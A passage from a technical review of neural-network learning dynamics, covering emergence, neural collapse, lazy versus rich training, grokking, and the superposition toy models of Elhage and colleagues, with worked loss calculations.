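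The same equations help explain how language models can learn individual skills suddenly while their total loss falls smoothly with longer training. If there are many skills and their frequencies follow a power law, the logistic curves add up to a smooth power law in the total loss. With the spread of frequencies used for the five tasks, the loss would fall roughly as training time to the power −0.375.

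### Neural collapse

A second application concerns neural collapse, the clustering of an image classifier's last-layer activations by class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports it in classifiers that were still being trained after they had stopped making mistakes on their training images. Each cluster shrank towards a single point. Measured from the average of all the classes, these points lay at equal distances and at equal angles to one another. With three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and with C classes the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1). The layer thus ends up with one direction per class, even if it has hundreds of neurons.

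Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) explained this in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* with a model that discards the images and all the earlier layers. Each training example gets its own vector of last-layer activations, which gradient descent can adjust freely. The model's output is WH plus a bias, where H contains these vectors and W is the final layer's weight matrix. Because W and H are both trainable, the model behaves like a two-layer linear network.

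In simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15 dimensions, gradient descent came closer to full collapse as the starting values shrank. Mixon and colleagues showed that training from small values first amplifies a particular arrangement, in which the activations for each class point the same way as that class's weights in W. On this arrangement, the strength λ of each direction in W satisfies

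dλ/dt = 2λ(√N − λ)

where N is the number of examples per class. This is the logistic equation again. Here, though, all the directions have the same final strength because the classes are equally common, so the data give the network no reason to learn one class before another. Directions with zero strength at the start stay at zero.

Mixon and colleagues used a squared-error loss, but most classifiers use cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) showed that gradient flow on cross-entropy also leads to collapse in a model whose activations are optimised directly, even without a penalty on large weights.

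These models explain the final arrangement on the training set well, but they cannot explain how a classifier handles a new image, because they define activations only for the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the activations of a standard image classifier did not collapse in the same way on test images. In several settings, networks that collapsed more on their training images did worse on test images.

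### Timing without construction

The parity model explains when skills appear but not how a network builds them. The neural collapse model doesn't explain how a network builds features either, because its features can take any position without being computed from an image.

Parity is an extreme case, because knowing one bit reveals nothing about whether three bits contain an even number of ones. The average product of the correct answer with any single input bit is zero, so the entire input-output correlation matrix is zero. A deep linear network trained on the raw bits would have no modes to learn. The solvable model represents finding and combining the three relevant bits with one number, the slowdown of 22.

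One calibrated number may have been enough for all five tasks because they were equally hard, each using three bits out of 32. If some tasks had used two bits and others four, each kind would probably have needed its own calibration, and a rare easy task might have been learned before a common hard one. Testing such a mix would show how far frequency alone can predict when a task is learned.

Nam and colleagues reply that skills of different frequency develop almost independently because they develop at different times. They only speculated about this in their 2024 paper, but in their 2025 position paper they treat it as a justification for using ready-made features.

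The reply is plausible for these tasks, but the experiment makes it easy for skills to stay separate because no input requires two of them. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its model cannot capture nonlinear interactions between skills. *Inductive Bias from Layerwise Structure and Backpropagation in Neural Networks*, Nam's 2024 doctoral thesis, describes the model as having "no feature learning", even though it approximates a network that does learn features. The position paper also concedes that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear activations.

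### Sequential learning in nonlinear networks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards explaining how nonlinear networks build features. It describes training in two-layer networks with small starting weights as a repeated two-step process. At first every neuron is dormant, with weights close to zero. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards whatever best matches the network's remaining error, and it grows faster as the match improves. Once one of them is large enough to affect the output, the loss drops, and all the active neurons adjust together until it levels off. This changes the remaining error, so the neurons that are still dormant turn in new directions.

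In linear networks, this process recovers the sequence of modes that Saxe and colleagues found. Kunin and colleagues also applied it to networks that use squaring as their activation function and learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. These networks learn to represent numbers with waves of different frequencies that nobody supplies in advance, and the theory predicts the order in which the waves appear. This answers part of the objection to the parity model. However, their proof that the process matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. For other networks, Kunin and colleagues rely on experiments.

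Zhang and colleagues give a more general reason for the stages. If a network with one hidden neuron has trained as far as it can, a wider network can represent the same solution by duplicating that neuron or by leaving the extra neurons at zero. The wider network's gradient is also zero there, but the point is usually a saddle because the extra neurons could still reduce the loss. A wide network can therefore pass through the best solutions of narrower ones, adding one or a few effective neurons each time. The same reasoning applies to the kernels of convolutional networks and to attention heads, which move information between positions in a transformer.

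Zhang and colleagues found that these stages can have two different causes. In linear networks, some directions grow faster than others because the data contain stronger correlations along them. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, some heads grow faster because they start with larger weights by chance. Even when the loss curves look similar, researchers can tell the causes apart by changing the data or the width. In simulations, as predicted, making all the correlations equally strong removed the later plateaus in the linear network but only shortened those in the attention model. Adding heads also shortened the attention model's plateaus, while widening the linear network made little difference.

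Not every network learns in stages. Large random starting weights usually prevent it, and Zhang and colleagues think that tanh networks probably do not generally learn this way. A tanh network is almost linear when its weights are small, so it begins like a linear network, but nothing then leads it to the next saddle. This supports Saxe and colleagues' caution about their own tanh experiment.

For deeper nonlinear networks, the proofs mostly cover how training leaves the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that when a deep ReLU network leaves the origin by the fastest route, one direction dominates in its later layers. In layer 16, the largest singular value is at least twice as large as any other. They suggest that the network then visits a series of saddles. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes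 proving this for the whole of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

Even one departure from a saddle can involve several features, so a drop in the loss need not correspond to one new feature. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied deep networks with smooth activations and a single output, trained on a target that was a sum of several nonlinear features. The networks began to learn all of these features together, in proportions fixed by the target and the input data. With only one output, the input-output correlation matrix has a single row and therefore a single mode, however many features contribute to it. Their theory requires this correlation to be nonzero, so it does not cover the parity tasks.

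## Which simplification removes feature learning?

A deep linear network changes its hidden representation during training, even though it can compute only linear functions. In a linearised network, training can only recombine functions fixed by the starting weights, though the result can be a complicated function of the input.

### Holding the gradient still

The linearised network keeps the first two terms of a network's Taylor expansion around its starting weights θ₀:

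f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight increases. The entries are usually nonlinear functions of x. Theorists often call them features too, in the loose sense of fixed functions that a linear model can add together. Training changes only θ − θ₀, which sets how much each entry contributes.

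In the two-weight network abx, this approximation removes the speed-up in learning that occurs as the weights grow. The product u = ab approaches the target s at the rate v(a² + b²)(s − u), where v is the input variance. The linearised version follows the same equation but holds a² + b² at its starting value. With v = 0.5, s = 1 and equal weights whose product starts at 0.001, the real network is halfway to its target at t = 6.9, while the linearised version takes until about t = 690.

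Now suppose the first-layer weight a starts at 10 and the second-layer weight b at 0. By the end of training, b has risen to about 0.1 and a has grown by only 0.005%. The sum a² + b² goes from 100 to about 100.02, so the linearised version is almost exact. This is lazy training because the output reaches its target while the hidden activation ax barely changes.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the dot product of the gradients at two inputs:

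K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

It measures how strongly a training step on x′ affects the output on x. Suppose there are N training examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Under gradient flow, the output on any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(the sum, over every training example i, of K(x, xᵢ) times (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ))

The same equation holds for an ordinary network, except that its kernel changes along with its weights. In a linearised network the kernel is constant, so the equation is linear and easy to solve. The training errors can be written as a sum of eigenvectors of the N × N matrix of kernel values. The component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to e^(−λt). All the components start shrinking as soon as training starts, without the plateaus of a deep linear network.

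If the output starts at zero and the kernel matrix is invertible, training ends at

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + c_N K(x, x_N)

where the coefficients c make the function fit every training example. This is kernel regression, an established method that bases each prediction on how similar the new input is to each training input. The architecture and starting weights determine the measure of similarity, and training only sets the coefficients.

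Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that under a common scaling of the weights, a network's neural tangent kernel approaches a limit as the hidden layers widen. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and in it the kernel stays constant during training. Each neuron's activation changes less as the layers widen, but together these small changes still have a large effect on the output.

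Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, measured how much the weights changed during training in ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width m. They trained each network for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. The relative change fell as 1/√m in the first and last layers and as 1/m in the middle layers. In further experiments, linearised versions closely matched real networks of practical size, including a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier.

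### What fixed features can and cannot explain

Kernel regression is simple enough for theorists to predict its average test error on a given dataset and target function. Simon and colleagues count these predictions among the main successes of linearised networks. The smaller a function's kernel eigenvalue, the more training examples it takes to learn. Jacot and colleagues noted that training also fits the functions with large eigenvalues first, which is a reason to stop early, before the network fits noise in the rest.

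Double descent does not require feature learning, because linearised models show it too. In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises near the size at which the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again.

The same models do much worse at explaining why neural networks perform so well. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trained widened versions of two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave test accuracies of 89.7% and 91.0%, while almost perfectly lazy training gave 61.7% and 56.7%. Two older methods that do not learn a representation scored 82.3% and 84.2%.

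These figures overstate how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features, because the lazy networks fit even their training images poorly, classifying only 61% and 55% of them correctly. Some of their error patterns had such small eigenvalues that gradient descent hardly reduced them. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4% test accuracy without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which is much better but still well below ordinary training.

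Chizat and colleagues concluded that networks which perform well are far from the lazy limit. Lee and colleagues acknowledged doubts about the linearised theory, but took its close match with real networks as evidence that it applies in practice. Both sets of measurements can be right, since the same architecture can train lazily or richly depending on its scale. But a good match with a lazy network is weak evidence of how other networks learn features. The linearised equations are solvable because the gradient is constant, which also means the network keeps the features it started with. Solving the same equations more accurately would therefore not restore feature learning.

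### How scale decides between lazy and rich training

Chizat and colleagues showed that almost any differentiable model can train lazily, including models unlike the very wide networks that first drew theorists' attention to lazy training. One way is to subtract the model's initial output, so that the output starts at zero, and multiply the result by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to change the output by 1. The gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so the linearised model stays accurate throughout training.

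Width can have the same effect. Suppose a two-layer network adds up the outputs of m neurons and multiplies the total by 1/√m. If each neuron's output changes by 1/√m in a helpful direction, the network's output changes by m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each output needs to change by only 0.01. If the multiplier is 1/m instead, each output has to change by about 1 at any width, and training stays rich.

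Chizat and colleagues compared the multipliers 1/√m and 1/m on a student network learning from a three-neuron teacher, with 100-dimensional inputs. As they added neurons to the student, its test error became high under 1/√m but stayed fairly close to zero under 1/m. Infinite width alone therefore does not prevent feature learning.

Simon and colleagues varied the scale of a student network's output while keeping its width at 200 neurons. The output was α/m times the sum of the neurons' outputs. The student's weights aligned with the teacher's directions at α = 0.1 but barely moved at α = 30. The original experiment by Chizat and colleagues used 20 student neurons and varied the size of the starting weights instead, with the same result. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, larger starting weights increased the test error until it levelled off at the linearised model's error.

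The relative scale of the layers' initial weights also matters. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studied two-layer networks in which one layer's weights started much larger than the other's. A ReLU neuron responds only to inputs on one side of a boundary, which is set by the direction of its incoming weights. If those weights start small and the outgoing weights start large, the incoming weights can change direction quickly without moving far. The neuron soon responds to different inputs, which speeds up feature learning. With the opposite imbalance, the directions stay almost fixed and training is lazy.

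Linear networks have no such boundaries, and Kunin and colleagues found that these networks learn features rapidly only when their layers are balanced. In ReLU networks, imbalance does not always hinder feature learning, so a researcher who studied only linear networks might draw the wrong conclusion about its effect.

This comparison also depends on how one measures laziness. Kunin and colleagues measure it by how little the kernel changes. In a linear network with one hidden neuron, small incoming weights and a large outgoing weight, the incoming weights turn towards the target while the kernel hardly changes. Training is lazy by this measure, but the hidden activations change considerably relative to their starting values, which meets the minimum definition of feature learning.

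### Grokking as late feature learning

In 2022, Power and others first reported that small networks trained on arithmetic problems can show a delayed improvement on new examples, which is called grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that such a network first fits the training data lazily, using the functions available at the start of training, and only later learns features that work on new data.

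They illustrated this with a two-layer network whose neurons compute h + εh²/2, where h is a neuron's weighted input and ε sets the strength of the quadratic part. The target was ½(β·x)², which depends only on the input's component along one direction, β. The network's starting kernel favours linear functions, but the target has no linear part, so the network began by fitting the training data with a linear function that raised its test loss. After roughly 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, its weights began to align with β and the test loss fell.

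On this account, grokking requires a lazy start, a starting kernel poorly suited to the task, and an intermediate amount of data. The network never generalises if it has too little data, and the training and test losses fall together if it has plenty. Kumar and colleagues tested the role of the kernel by using random inputs and taking eigenvectors of the starting kernel matrix as the labels. The network generalised immediately when the label was the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, grokked when it was the 70th, and failed to generalise when it was the 100th.

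Kumar and colleagues tested the lazy start by changing the output scale α. Lowering α shortened the delay and eventually removed it, both in the polynomial task and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Earlier researchers had made a classifier of handwritten digits grok by enlarging its starting weights. Lowering α removed the delay there too, without changing the size of those weights.

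Nam and colleagues use a solvable linear model to explain why these adjustments are interchangeable. In their model, training becomes richer as the size of the starting weights, after any output scaling, decreases relative to the size of the target. Shrinking the weights, shrinking the output and enlarging the target all reduce this ratio. In a nonlinear network, starting the first layer with small weights relative to the later ones can also speed up feature learning. Kunin and colleagues did this by reducing the starting size of a one-layer transformer's embedding, which turns its inputs into vectors and contains less than 6% of its parameters. The transformer then grokked significantly sooner.

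Grokking can occur without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Kumar and colleagues observed it in a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, and the network's weights grew during training. This is a counterexample to an older explanation, which holds that weight decay causes grokking by gradually pushing a network from memorised answers towards a simpler general solution. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also reports delayed generalisation without weight decay. Weight decay can still affect the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes fast convergence to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift to the rich one, and cites earlier work in which the change came later and less sharply without weight decay.

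The word "transition" may suggest too sudden a change. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the representation improves slowly throughout training, while the output layer stays biased towards the training examples until the representation is good enough. Other researchers compare grokking to a phase transition in physics, but *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds that they disagree about which kind.

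Feature learning may not cause every case of delayed generalisation. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) studies the delay in linear models, so a late rise in test accuracy alone is weak evidence of feature learning. Kumar and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also observed the weights aligning with the target and controlled the delay by changing α.

### Where learned features save data

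The polynomial target in the grokking experiment is an example of a single-index model, in which the answer depends on the input only through its component along one direction. A multi-index model uses a few directions:

y = g(u₁·x, u₂·x, …, u_r·x)

where r is much smaller than the input dimension d. The parity tasks in the emergence experiment have a similar structure, since each answer depends on only three of the 32 task bits.

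With random starting weights and inputs spread evenly in all directions, a wide network's kernel initially has no preferred direction. To learn a quadratic target, kernel regression has to fit a coefficient for every square and product of the input coordinates, even if the target depends on only one direction. With 100 coordinates, there are 5,050 of these terms. For a polynomial of degree q in d coordinates, the number of examples required grows roughly as d^q.

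A network that learns features can turn its weights towards the relevant directions and then fit a function of only a few variables. Kumar and colleagues cite results in which two-layer networks learn high-degree polynomials of this kind from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. For a quadratic target with d = 1,000, that suggests thousands of examples instead of about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

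These results prove that some nonlinear networks need less data than kernel methods, and show why. They usually assume Gaussian inputs and a target with the right structure, so they do not establish how much data feature learning saves on natural images or text. Simon and colleagues consider such models a promising way to move beyond linearisation, but note that each captures only part of nonlinear learning and that no common theory yet connects them.

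### Learning rates and fine-tuning

The theory of lazy training has also helped engineers avoid it. If they widen a transformer under the standard scaling, the best learning rate usually falls, so they have to search for it again at each size. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is the rule mentioned earlier for reusing a learning rate on a wider network, and it avoids this search. It adjusts the starting weights and learning rates with width so that hidden activations keep changing by a similar amount. Simon and colleagues show results in which the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP across transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text.

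μP came from asking which scalings still allow useful learning in infinitely wide networks. Under every scaling that neither blows up nor stops learning altogether, the features either stay frozen or evolve. The linearised network describes the frozen case, and μP is designed to make the features evolve.

Lazy training may still describe fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further for a particular purpose. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning is often close to linear in the weights. This is compatible with rich learning during the original training, because the expansion now starts from the trained weights and its gradients already reflect what the model has learned about language. A kernel calculation could then predict how fine-tuning will change the model's outputs, but it would take the existing features as given, much as the solvable parity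 model did with the parity functions.

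## Why does superposition need a nonlinearity?

Training can change what a hidden layer represents without causing superposition, where the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. To find out when superposition occurs, Elhage and colleagues compared two small models that are identical except for a ReLU at the output. Superposition doesn't help the linear model, however sparse the features are, but it helps the ReLU model a great deal once the features are sparse enough.

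### Two models, one difference

Both models compress n feature values into m hidden dimensions and then try to reconstruct them:

Linear model: x′ = WᵀWx + b

ReLU output model: x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Both models store the features linearly, as h = Wx, so the ReLU only affects how they read the features back. Both read with Wᵀ, which makes each feature's direction unambiguous. The bias lets a model output the average value of any feature it doesn't store.

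The synthetic data imitate three properties that Elhage and colleagues expect real features to have: they are usually absent, they outnumber the neurons, and some matter more than others. Each feature is independently zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, a choice they describe as arbitrary. The loss is the average of

I₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + I₂(x₂ − x₂′)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − xₙ′)²

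where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much a real network's task would depend on feature i.

### Why overlap never pays in the linear model

The linear model is easiest to analyse with whitened inputs, here with mean zero and variance one. Suppose also that every importance is 1. The model then needs no bias, and its output for feature i is

|wᵢ|²xᵢ + (the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ)

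Subtracting this from xᵢ, squaring and averaging removes all the cross terms, because the inputs are uncorrelated. Adding up the errors for all the features gives

L = Σ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum rewards the model for representing features, since each term falls from 1 to 0 as a direction grows from nothing to length one. The second sum is the cost of interference. It penalises every overlap, whether positive or negative.

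This loss is also the sum of the squared entries of the identity matrix minus WᵀW, which equals the sum of (1 − λ)² over the n eigenvalues λ of WᵀW. W has only m rows, so at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero. The remaining n − m each contribute 1, so the loss cannot fall below n − m. A model reaches that minimum by giving m features a dimension each and dropping the rest. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) uses the same argument for sparse inputs.

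Overlapping directions can match this minimum but cannot go below it. For example, a linear model could place three features in a plane at 120° to one another, each with squared length 2/3. The first sum is then 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and the second is 6 × (1/3)² = 2/3, for a total of 1. The total is also 1 if the model stores two features perfectly and drops the third.

When features differ in importance, the model keeps the m most important ones, because dropping the other n − m increases the loss least. This is equivalent to scaling each feature by the square root of its importance and then applying principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which data vary most. Saxe and colleagues' theory also predicts this behaviour for a deep linear network with a narrow hidden layer.

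The sparse data are not whitened, but this has little effect. The bias accounts for the average values, and every feature has the same variance, p/3 − p²/4, which multiplies the whole loss. Changing p therefore rescales the loss without changing which weights are best.

### What the ReLU removes

With a ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once. If p is 0.01 and there are 20 features, about 82% of inputs contain no active feature, 17% contain one and 2% contain more. When no feature is active, the only possible errors come from positive biases. When feature i alone is active, with value 1, the other outputs should all be zero. Elhage and colleagues add up the errors on such inputs to get

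Σ (1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)²

This resembles the linear loss, except that negative overlaps add nothing to the interference term when the bias is zero or negative. The model can therefore point two features in opposite directions without interference on inputs where only one is active. In the linear model, the same arrangement causes an error whenever either feature is active.

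A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Suppose two feature directions of length one have a dot product of 0.1. When one feature has the value 1, the reading for the other is 0.1, and a bias of −0.1 brings it to zero. But the same bias lowers every correct reading by 0.1 and erases any value below 0.1. The model can partly compensate by lengthening its feature directions.

Trained models make this trade. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) studied a version that can use different weights for storing and reading. In one model, with 512 features and p = 0.045, each output multiplied its own feature by about 1.29 and added a bias of about −0.18. Without interference, this model outputs 0 for any value below 0.14, 0.62 for a value of 0.62, and 1.11 for a value of 1.

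The drawback is smaller if features are simply on or off, because a model can then rescale the values that remain after the ReLU. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that for such features, a suitable bias usually identifies exactly which ones are active. This requires that the directions be spread evenly with little overlap, and that the average number of active features be at most of order m/log n.

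### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden dimension. If W = [1, −1], then h = x₁ − x₂, and a ReLU with no bias gives the outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only the first feature is active, the outputs are x₁ and 0, which match the input exactly. The same holds for the second feature.

Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability p². If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4. In general both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, so the loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

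Alternatively, the model can give one feature the whole dimension and predict the other's mean, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, which is p/3 − p²/4 because the feature's average square is p/3.

| Configuration | Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = [1, −1] with a ReLU and no bias | p²/3 | 0.0033 | 0.083 | 0.27 |
| The same weights without the ReLU | 2p/3 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
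| One feature stored, the other predicted by its mean | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Superposition has a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which happens when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, dropping a feature gives about nine times the loss of superposition. This ratio grows as p shrinks, because dropping a feature adds loss whenever that feature appears, while superposition adds loss only when both features appear together.

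By the eigenvalue argument, no linear model with one hidden dimension can achieve a loss below p/3 − p²/4, even with separate reading weights. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two on/off features are stored in opposite directions, the best linear prediction of either one from h explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are.

These figures compare fixed configurations, but a trained model can have any weights. At p = 4/7, lengthening both directions by about 6% lowers the superposition loss from 0.109 to 0.105, so superposition remains better slightly beyond that point. The threshold also depends on how the feature values are distributed. If active features always had the value 1, the two features would cancel completely when both were active, and the superposition loss would be 2p². The loss from dropping one feature would be p − p², so the threshold would fall to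 1/3.

The result also holds for more than two features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) starts with a ReLU model that stores m features on separate axes and drops the others, then adds one of the missing features in the direction opposite to a stored one. As in the two-feature case, representing the new feature lowers the loss by p/3 − p²/4, and the new interference raises it by p²/3. When features are sparse and equally important, a model without superposition can therefore always improve by adopting some.

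### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues first trained both models on 20 features with five hidden dimensions. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last counted about a thousandth as much as the first. They measured the length of each feature's direction, which is near 1 if the model stored the feature and near 0 if it didn't. To see whether a feature shared its dimension with others, they projected all the other features' directions onto that feature's direction and added up the squares.

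The linear model stored the five most important features at every level of sparsity. The ReLU model did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, while the most important kept their own. At the highest sparsity, every feature shared dimensions, and the model allowed some positive interference and used negative biases. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

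The models differed only in the ReLU, so the experiment shows that the nonlinearity matters when the task is to reconstruct independent features with a small squared error.

### The phase diagram

So many features change at once in that experiment that it is hard to see what determines how the model represents any one of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore went back to two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map of the results has three regions, in which the model does not represent the second feature, stores it in superposition or gives it the whole dimension. They called the map a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

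They also calculated a theoretical version by comparing the losses of W = [1, 0], W = [0, 1] and W = [1, −1]. The earlier arithmetic gives its boundaries. If the second feature has importance I, between 0 and 1, superposition costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping that feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Superposition wins when

p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For equal importances, this is 4/7 again. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is 0.16, because storing it risks errors in a much more important feature. By symmetry, the threshold is also 0.16 if the second feature is ten times as important as the first, but above it the model drops the first feature.

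In this calculation, the best configuration changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, a change physicists call a first-order phase transition. Elhage and colleagues found similar regions for three features in two dimensions, though their theoretical version left out the case where all three features overlap at once.

### What replications added

Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were among those who reproduced some of the main results. They wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, so the findings are unlikely to come from a programming error.

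In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind derived the exact loss of the two-feature model for all weights, leaving out the bias. His solution includes a regime not covered by the three fixed configurations, in which both weights are close to 1/√2. This happens when features are dense and both are important. The model then stores only the sum of the two values and outputs half of it for each, so the individual values can't be recovered. By Shi and colleagues' definition, this is overlap without superposition.

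The missing bias probably helps to explain this regime. Without a bias, a model that drops a feature can only predict zero for it, which gives a loss of p/3. Merging two equally important features gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, which is always lower than the loss from dropping one. Merging also beats the opposite arrangement when p is above 4/7. With a bias, a model that drops a feature can predict its mean, and the advantage of merging disappears.

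McGrath's solution also shows that in some places the best weights move smoothly from one arrangement towards another, which explains a blurred area in the map of trained models. The switch between opposite and merged features, however, appears abrupt. For some settings the loss has two separate minima, and near a boundary the better one can be harder to reach by training, so a trained model may end up in the wrong phase.

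Stopping training too early can also produce a misleading diagram. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a rerun that included models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did. Sparse features give a model little to learn from on each input, so longer training is most necessary in the settings where researchers most expect superposition.

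### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the regions of the phase diagram as the result of dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (the sum, over every feature j including i, of (wᵢ·wⱼ)²)

A feature with its own dimension has a capacity of 1, each of two features with equal lengths and opposite directions has 1/2, and a feature that the model doesn't represent has 0. The capacities add up to at most m.

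Training should allocate capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this amount when the feature's capacity reaches 1. It gets none if even the first increment would reduce the loss by less. If each increment reduces the loss by less than the last, several features will share dimensions. If each reduces it by more, the loss is lowest when the model represents some features fully and drops the others, so superposition does not occur.

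To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model, which computes something instead of reconstructing its input. The correct output is a single number, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the inputs, and it adds up their outputs and a bias. For independent inputs with mean zero and variance one, the average loss with the best bias is

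(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

κ is the average of x⁴, or kurtosis, which is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it. The formula has the same two parts as the linear loss, one for representing features and one for interference. Sparsity multiplies both parts by the same factor in the linear model, but here it increases only the first, so interference matters less by comparison.

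The returns diminish, and features can share dimensions, only when κ is above 3, its value for a normal distribution. If the values of active features are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing requires p to be below 0.6. This is close to the 4/7 of the two-feature example, but the models differ so much that the agreement is probably a coincidence. When κ is 3 or less, the best network represents only the m most important features. When κ is above 3, a feature shares dimensions if its importance lies between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ, where λ depends on how many dimensions are available and how many features compete for them.

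This account explains why important features keep their own dimensions while less important ones share dimensions or are not represented. The reasoning about returns also applies to other networks, as long as extra capacity never increases the loss and the weights can produce any permitted division of capacity, but the threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic model.

### Does it have to be a ReLU?

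A model's activation function affects how much superposition it uses. While replicating the original experiments, the Redwood group found that the reconstruction model's phase diagram looked quite different when the activation function changed. Scherlis and colleagues later compared squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoother relative of ReLU) in both toy models, with six features in either three or five dimensions.

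Their own model produced the same general pattern with all three activation functions, and capacity rose smoothly from 0 to 1 in the region where features shared dimensions. In the reconstruction model, capacity stayed close to 1/2 over a large area, presumably because features had formed opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, that model put a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The diagram therefore depends on the task as well as on the activation function.

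Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner show that superposition can also be worthwhile when an odd power, such as the cube, replaces the ReLU. They used feature values that were equally likely to be positive or negative. A cube shrinks small readings much more than large ones, so it reduces interference even though it cannot discard it according to sign. A reading of 1 stays at 1, while interference of 0.3 becomes 0.027.

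One measure of superposition's benefit is how far the model can reduce its loss compared with always predicting zero. Without superposition, or without a nonlinearity, the reduction is at most of order pm. With a cubic nonlinearity, it reaches order pm³ if p is no more than about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features. For ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the reduction is worth roughly a thousand features instead of roughly ten. For less sparse features, the upper and lower bounds on the reduction do not meet, so the size of the benefit remains open.

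Cowsik and colleagues find that the ReLU is close to the best choice for reconstructing sparse values between 0 and 1. When a model has many equally important features, replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. They reason that such a function receives only the sum of a feature's value and the interference, and has no other information to separate them.

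### From two features to ten thousand

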